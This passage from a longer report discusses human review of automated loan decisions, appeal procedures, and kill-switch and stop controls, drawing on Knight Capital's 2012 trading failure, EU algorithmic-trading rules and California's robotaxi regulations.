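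People can also override a block that was correct. Suppose the lender's fraud check holds a payment and displays 40 warnings in one box, with a single button to dismiss them all. An employee who sees such boxes every day will probably press the button, even when one of the warnings matters. The software should show the most serious warning by itself and require a separate response to it. For payments above a certain amount, it should also require a second person's approval.

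### What to record about each review

To judge the quality of a review, the lender needs more than the override fields in the Decision Event Schema. It should also record:

- which documents the reviewer opened, and for how long
- the reviewer's provisional decision, if the software asked for one before showing the score
- any fact that the reviewer had and the software lacked
- the approval tier, and the second person's decision where there was one
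- confirmation that the new outcome reached every system that had received the old one.

The software should create the same record when a reviewer agrees with the system as when they override it. A log of overrides alone would not show that someone confirmed 75 refusals in ten minutes. In Australia's Robodebt system, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. Recording how long each file stayed open would have been a simple way to detect this. Eight seconds is good evidence that nobody read the file, although a longer time does not prove that someone did.

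Agreeing with the system and overriding it should take equal effort. If an override requires a paragraph and a confirmation takes one click, tired reviewers will confirm. In both cases, the lender could ask the reviewer to pick the document that settled the matter from a list of those in the file. A selection is also harder to fake than a sentence the reviewer can paste into every record.

### When no reviewer is available

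The software needs a default for cases that nobody reviews in time, and the safest one depends on which mistake is easier to repair. A benefits agency should keep paying, because recovering two weeks of payments is easier than undoing an eviction. The lender should hold an unreviewed refusal and tell the applicant how long the wait may be. A bank that suspects fraud might hold a transfer for an hour and telephone the customer. None of them should count a person's failure to respond against that person, the way MiDAS did.

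Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, list what an AI agent could do besides wait, depending on how much confidence the evidence supports: proceed, proceed with a warning, retry, use a fallback, refer the case to a person, or terminate. This is also an untested proposal. At the lender, the software could ask the applicant for a payslip while it waits, and the payslip might settle the question before a reviewer is free.

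A shortage of reviewers can be harder to handle than a complete absence. If ten of the 27 reviewers are ill, the other 17 can deal with 1,275 refusals a day, leaving 725 unreviewed. A manager could clear the queue by cutting the time per file to just under four minutes, and the daily report would look normal. To prevent this, the software can limit how many files it gives each reviewer in a day. The manager then has to borrow staff, accept fewer applications or let people wait, and senior managers can see each of these. If the queue keeps growing, the lender may have to stop automatic refusals.

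### The applicant's right to argue

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews research published from 2016 to 2021 and uses it to develop a framework for systems that people can challenge. One feature of the framework is human review on request. The person contesting a decision must be able to make an argument, not just have the same file checked again, and someone with authority to change the decision must answer it. The answer should explain why the decision is justified, and describing the model's calculation doesn't do that. The framework still needs testing in practice.

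*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes the European Data Protection Board's requirement that oversight be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines intervention by the person's competence and authority to change the output, which a call-centre employee who can only repeat the refusal does not have.

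For the refused applicant, the route could work as follows:

1. The notice states that the lender used a monthly income of €1,100, and asks whether this is right. It gives a link and a telephone number.
2. She marks the €800 payment as wages and attaches a payslip. The lender keeps her application open.
3. A reviewer who has not handled the case reads her evidence before seeing the old score, and can call her with questions.
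4. Within five working days, she receives a new decision that responds to what she said.
5. The recorded reason, "missed wage", starts a search for other applicants with the same problem.

AlgorithmWatch reports that the Polish jobseekers could not challenge the computer's decision or demand human intervention, and had no right to learn how the system had used their data.

Even a good appeal procedure reaches few of the people it is meant for. Of the 85 applicants who remain wrongly refused after team A's review, perhaps one in ten will appeal. Eight or nine then get a correction and about 76 do not. Green argues that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review, and that the harm may already have happened by the time someone asks. Alfrink and colleagues suggest letting other organisations act on people's behalf, allowing groups to contest decisions together, and publishing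 appeals so that people can compare their treatment. At the lender, the search in step 5 probably matters most, because it helps applicants who never complained.

### Who takes the blame

Green argues that human review also moves responsibility from the leaders who choose a system to the staff who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies had made the decisions that put it into use.

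In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) doubts that companies will ever employ enough reviewers to examine every decision properly. If they did, he argues, those people could make the decisions themselves and the company would not need the software. Reviewers therefore carry responsibility for decisions they have little power to change.

Checking a decision often takes less work than making it, whereas Clyde's argument depends on the two taking about the same amount. A person can identify a cleaning company's payment in a minute and leave the rest of the calculation to software. But Clyde is right about the design in which 27 people confirm 2,000 refusals at six minutes each, because their approval would mostly make the refusals look better examined than they were.

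According to Sterz and colleagues, people are morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they had the power to prevent it, enough knowledge of the situation and control over their own actions. A reviewer who had six minutes and no access to the bank payments lacked that knowledge, so whoever set those limits is at fault for the missed wage. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that the law may assign responsibility differently. The EDPS wants investigators to ask why the system let an error through before they ask why a particular employee failed to stop it. The lender can make such an investigation possible by recording who approved the time per file, the screen layout and the number of staff, along with the latest results from planted cases.

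Green would go further and require evidence before a government agency starts using an algorithm. The agency would have to publish a written justification, including research showing that its proposed form of human review works, and could not proceed without public review and approval. He adds that even perfect reviewers would not make an unjust system acceptable, and that their presence might protect it from criticism.

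A private lender could adopt the first part of his proposal by testing its reviewers on planted cases before launch. If they caught only 15% of wrong refusals, the lender should not describe them to its supervisor as an effective safeguard. Employing 27 people to reduce the day's errors from 100 to 90 is also expensive, and the money would probably prevent more wrong refusals if spent on the software that reads bank payments.

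## Stopping or limiting the whole system

Reviewers correct decisions one at a time, so even good reviewers cannot keep up with a fault that affects many applicants at once. Suppose the supplier of the lender's income software installs an update one morning, and from then on the software leaves the second wage of anyone with two jobs unclassified. The lender then needs to stop or limit the whole system, and it has several ways to do so:

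| Control | At the lender | Decisions in progress | People waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause new decisions | Software accepts applications but holds all outcomes, or only refusals | Unsent notices wait | Get a message with an expected time |
| Lower limits | Software approves loans only up to €2,000 | Larger applications join the reviewers' queue | Wait longer for larger loans |
| Exclude a group or region | Anyone with two regular payers goes to a reviewer | Software moves undecided cases in that group | Wait longer if they belong to the group |
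| Return to an earlier version | Model, rules, settings and income software go back together | Software restarts undecided cases from the first step | Wait briefly |
| Switch to manual work | Reviewers decide every case | Reviewers take the oldest first | Wait a long time, since reviewers handle 500 of 10,000 daily applications |
| Shut down | Lender accepts no applications | Staff finish each case or hand it back | Have to apply elsewhere |

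For this fault, holding only refusals would probably do the least damage. On an ordinary day, the software could still approve about 7,500 applications and reviewers could decide the 500 borderline ones, while about 2,000 refusals waited. If a fault overstated incomes, the right response would be to hold approvals instead.

If a stop comes before the lender sends the notice or releases the money, it only delays the applicant. The lender should therefore place the stop just before those two steps, where it can still block every outcome.

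AI agents need finer controls, because a stop may interrupt them halfway through a task. Tallam lists six interventions between allowing an action and blocking it: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until a condition is met, or roll back its effect. Rollback is the least dependable, because although the lender can withdraw a draft notice, it cannot take back a loan that the customer has spent.

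### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock trading is one of the few fields in which the law requires such controls. Knight Capital, an American broker, failed to stop its own software in August 2012. The account below comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the proceedings without admitting or denying the findings.

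1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on the servers that sent orders to the exchanges.
2. In 2005, it moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled a customer's order. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code on eight servers in stages. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed the eighth server, and no second person checked.
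4. On 1 August, starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
5. At the opening, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer tell that it had filled them.
6. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit, raise an alarm or stop any orders.
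7. Technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then began running Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It lost over $460 million.

Knight had given its technicians no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it first. The lender should let the engineer on call stop the system first and investigate afterwards. As step 7 shows, returning to an earlier version is safe only if every part goes back together and someone has recently tested the combination. Knight also had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The lender's equivalent would be an alarm that sounds whenever the software produces more outcomes than it received applications.

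This happened even though the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but the staff had mostly listed the existing controls without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

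### What European trading rules add

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order; otherwise it could not cancel selectively. *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset, at once, though the firm does not need a single button for all its systems. CQG's *Emergency Controls* describes a commercial trading platform where users can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, security or algorithm, and must confirm the request.

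The kill function reaches only orders that nobody has filled yet, so it would not have reversed Knight's completed trades. The regulation therefore surrounds it with other duties:

- Monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of the event.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must disable itself until a designated employee switches it back on.
- Compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function, or be able at all times to contact someone who does.
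- The firm must be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, and must test its arrangements every year.
- To release an order that a control has blocked, the firm needs a check by its risk staff and approval from a designated person, and may do so only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances.

The lender receives about seven applications a minute, so it doesn't need five-second alerts. The rules about people are more useful. For example, a manager could release one urgent application during a hold without lifting the hold for everyone.

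### Stops that outsiders can trigger

Under a California statute in force since 1 July 2026, reproduced by FindLaw, a police officer, firefighter or dispatcher can order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. The official sends the company a message that identifies the area and sets an initial duration, which the official can later extend. The company must direct its fleet to comply within two minutes, but the statute sets no deadline for the last car to leave. Companies must also answer a dedicated emergency telephone line within 30 seconds.

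During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A California rule will penalise companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026).

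The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has longer-lasting powers. Until April 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit. When cars run by the company Cruise blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV considered both options too drastic and negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. It can now limit the size of a fleet, where and how fast its cars drive, and in what weather, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

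California's DMV can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", which its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury unless operations stop or are scaled back before an investigation can finish. In November 2026 the DMV used this power to order Waymo off the state's freeways. According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), Waymo said the order followed "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101.

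Companies have some protection against a mistaken order. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department normally gives 30 days' notice. After an immediate order, the company has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force meanwhile. However, the department's director or one of its employees hears the case. To restart, the company must describe how it has fixed the problem, and the department must be satisfied.

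### A regulator's switch or a regulator's order

California's officials send instructions, and the company carries them out. A regulator could instead hold a switch that halts a system directly.

A switch would let an outsider stop the system faster, but speed matters most when the outsider learns of the danger first, as when a fire officer knows about a fire before the car company does. A lender's regulator usually learns of a fault from complaints or audits, weeks or months after it began, so stopping the system a few minutes sooner would make little difference.

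The switch would also create dangers. If a financial supervisor held a switch for every bank, a thief with the right password could halt lending across a country. If an official pressed it by mistake, the bank and its customers would dispute who should pay for the losses. An official under political pressure could use it against an unpopular lender. A written order to stop, with reasons, is easier to challenge than the use of a switch. It also leaves the lender, which knows the state of each application, responsible for stopping safely.

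The best argument for a switch is that an operator may stall or mislead the regulator. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly's paper, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before the dragging.

As a compromise, a third party can enforce a suspension, so that the authority does not need its own switch. In trading, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires each venue to have a kill function for its members' orders. The venue uses it when a member cannot cancel its own orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or the authority has suspended trading. In lending, a credit agency could similarly refuse a lender's automatic enquiries while still answering those from the lender's reviewers.

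For most lenders, an order with a short deadline seems better than a switch, provided the regulator can reach someone able to act on it. European trading firms must ensure that the authority can reach their monitoring staff at all times, and must regularly test the contact arrangements, including those used outside trading hours. A lender could also give its supervisor a read-only count of its automatic decisions, so that the supervisor can see the number fall to zero.

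### Who may stop the lender's system

The lender should write down in advance who may use each control. One possible version is:

| Control | Who may start it | Evidence | Review within | Who must hear | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold refusals | Automatic trigger; engineer on call | One alert, or the same fault reported by two reviewers | 1 hour | Head of credit risk, reviewers | Head of credit risk |
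| Pause all decisions | Engineer on call | A fault that could affect approvals too | 4 hours | Also applicants and the supplier | Head of credit risk, after a second engineer's check |
| Lower limits | Head of credit risk | More errors or defaults on large loans | 5 working days | Reviewers, internal auditor | Head of credit risk |
| Exclude a group | Head of credit risk and data protection officer | Errors concentrated in that group | 2 working days | Internal auditor, people in the group who apply | The same two people |
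| Earlier version | Head of credit risk | The fault began with a known change, and the old version passed a recent test | 1 working day | Supplier, internal auditor | Head of credit risk, after tests of the new version |
| Manual work | Head of credit risk | No tested version works | 1 working day | Chief executive, supervisor, applicants | Chief executive |
| Shut down | Chief executive; an authority or court by order | Serious harm that milder controls cannot prevent | 1 working day | Board, supervisor, applicants | Chief executive, with the consent of any authority or court that ordered it |

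Under the rules in the table, stopping the system is easier than restarting it. The engineer can place a hold without permission, because a head of credit risk with lending targets has a reason to wait for more evidence. The lender should not penalise an engineer for a false alarm made in good faith. It should also notify its supplier and the competent authority when the AI Act requires this.

If nobody carries out the review in time, the control should stay on and the software should alert the next manager up. California's emergency zones can expire by themselves because fires end, but a software fault continues until someone fixes it.

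### How many people each minute affects

If the lender's 10,000 daily applications arrive evenly around the clock, a fault that runs for 2 hours 40 minutes touches about 1,100 people. One that someone halts after ten minutes touches about 70. The invented timings below show where the difference could come from:

| Stage | Slow response | People | Fast response | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | 50 minutes | 347 | 5 minutes | 35 |
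| Reach someone with authority | 30 minutes | 208 | 2 minutes | 14 |
| Decide to stop | 60 minutes | 417 | 2 minutes | 14 |
| Carry out the stop | 20 minutes | 139 | 1 minute | 7 |
| Total | 160 minutes | 1,111 | 10 minutes | 70 |

A faster switch alone would spare only about 130 people. Letting the engineer stop the system before anyone has found the cause would spare about 400. If applications arrived only during a 12-hour day, all these numbers would double.

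The fast response also depends on an alarm within five minutes. If nobody notices for three days, 30,000 applications will have gone through, and saving two hours at the end will hardly matter.

### Automatic triggers and false alarms

An obvious trigger is an unusual number of refusals. Suppose the lender normally refuses 20% of applicants and checks them in batches of 70, so that an average batch has 14 refusals. If the alarm goes off at 24 refusals, chance alone will set it off about 190 times a year, and staff will learn to ignore it. If it goes off at 28, there will be only about five false alarms a year.

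But that alarm would be slow to catch the faulty update. If 5% of applicants have two jobs and the software now refuses them all, the overall refusal rate rises only from 20% to 24%. On average, the alarm would take about three days to go off.

A trigger that measures something closer to the fault works much better. Suppose the software normally leaves a regular payment unclassified in 1% of applications, about four an hour, and the update raises this to 6%, about 25 an hour. An alarm set at 15 an hour would catch the fault in the first full hour about 99% of the time, and would go off by chance about once in four years. Real applications come in waves, for example after an advertising campaign, so the lender should test its thresholds on data from past months.

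The harm from a false alarm depends on what the trigger does. If it holds refusals for half an hour while an engineer checks, about 40 people get their refusals slightly later. A full shutdown can do more harm than the fault. In October 2021, a test car run by Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The California State Assembly's paper cites a federal investigation that found the driving system had shut itself off less than 2.5 seconds earlier. A diagnostic check could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location.

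### Suppliers and shared models

The supplier in this example caused the fault, but the lender must be able to stop the system without the supplier's help. It can do this by blocking the supplier's answers at its own end. European trading firms remain fully responsible for their legal duties even when they buy or outsource the software.

A lender may be unable to return to an earlier version if the supplier updates the software for all its customers at once. Sharma and Shah propose that systems request a named capability, such as reading an income from bank statements, rather than a specific supplier's product, so that another supplier offering the same capability can take over. The lender would still have to test the replacement on its own past applications, because the two products may classify wages differently.

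The second supplier may rely on the same underlying model. If forty banks use that model and each receives 10,000 applications a day, one fault affects about 280 applications a minute, and an applicant refused by one bank may meet the same error at the next. The lender should ask each supplier which models it uses, and keep at least one fallback that uses none of them. A short list of handwritten rules for small loans might be enough.

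### Practising the stop

European trading firms must test that their systems and controls can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. These tests must not affect live trading. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a weekend recovery test in October 2011, because one of its trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday. Knight fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

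The lender can practise a small stop on the live system. Once a quarter, at an unannounced time, a manager calls the engineer to ask for a hold on refusals. The organiser times each stage, checks that no refusal goes out, and ends the hold after ten minutes. About 14 people wait slightly longer. Practising manual work takes much more staff time, since the applications from a single half-hour would occupy 13 reviewers for a day.

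The exercise should also cover the backlog. After a one-day pause, the software could decide most of the 10,000 waiting applications within minutes, but reviewers would have 500 extra files, a full day's work. By then, people who need money quickly may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher price. The problem is worse for a benefits agency, because shutting down its whole system could stop payments to everyone. Michigan's agency could switch off automated fraud findings and keep paying benefits because the two functions were separate. Designers should keep such functions separate.

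### Restarting and repairing

Before the system restarts, a second engineer should confirm that every server runs the same version, a check that Knight lacked. European trading firms must set limits on the number and value of orders before they deploy an algorithm. The lender could similarly release 1% of the held applications, compare the results with reviewers' decisions, and then release the rest.

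Stopping the fault does nothing for the people it has already affected. Michigan's settlement came more than eight years after the agency switched off its automated findings. With good decision records, the lender could work much faster:

1. **Find the period.** The supplier may not have changed the version number, so an analyst looks for the moment when unclassified payments became more common. The search starts some hours earlier, to be safe.
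2. **Find the people.** Of the 1,111 applicants in the period, about 56 have regular payments from two employers.
3. **Decide again.** In a separate copy of the system, the analyst corrects the incomes and replays the 56 decisions. Suppose 31 people were approved anyway, six would still be refused, 11 should have been approved, and eight should have gone to a reviewer.
4. **Correct the outcome.** The lender reopens the 19 cases without asking anyone to apply again. It sends the new outcome to every system that received the old one, and asks the credit agency to remove any enquiry that could count against the applicant.
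5. **Tell people.** The 19 receive an explanation and a way to claim costs, such as a more expensive loan they took elsewhere. The six receive a corrected notice, because the old one relied on the wrong income.
6. **Check the search.** Someone outside the credit team reads a random sample of the other 1,055 files, in case the update caused a second fault.

If the fault had overstated incomes, some people would have received loans they could not afford. The lender should offer them easier terms and bear the loss, since the mistake was its own.

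The lender should then run the same search over all its older records to find other people like the refused applicant. If it has already deleted some of the records, it can only publish a notice and ask people to come forward.
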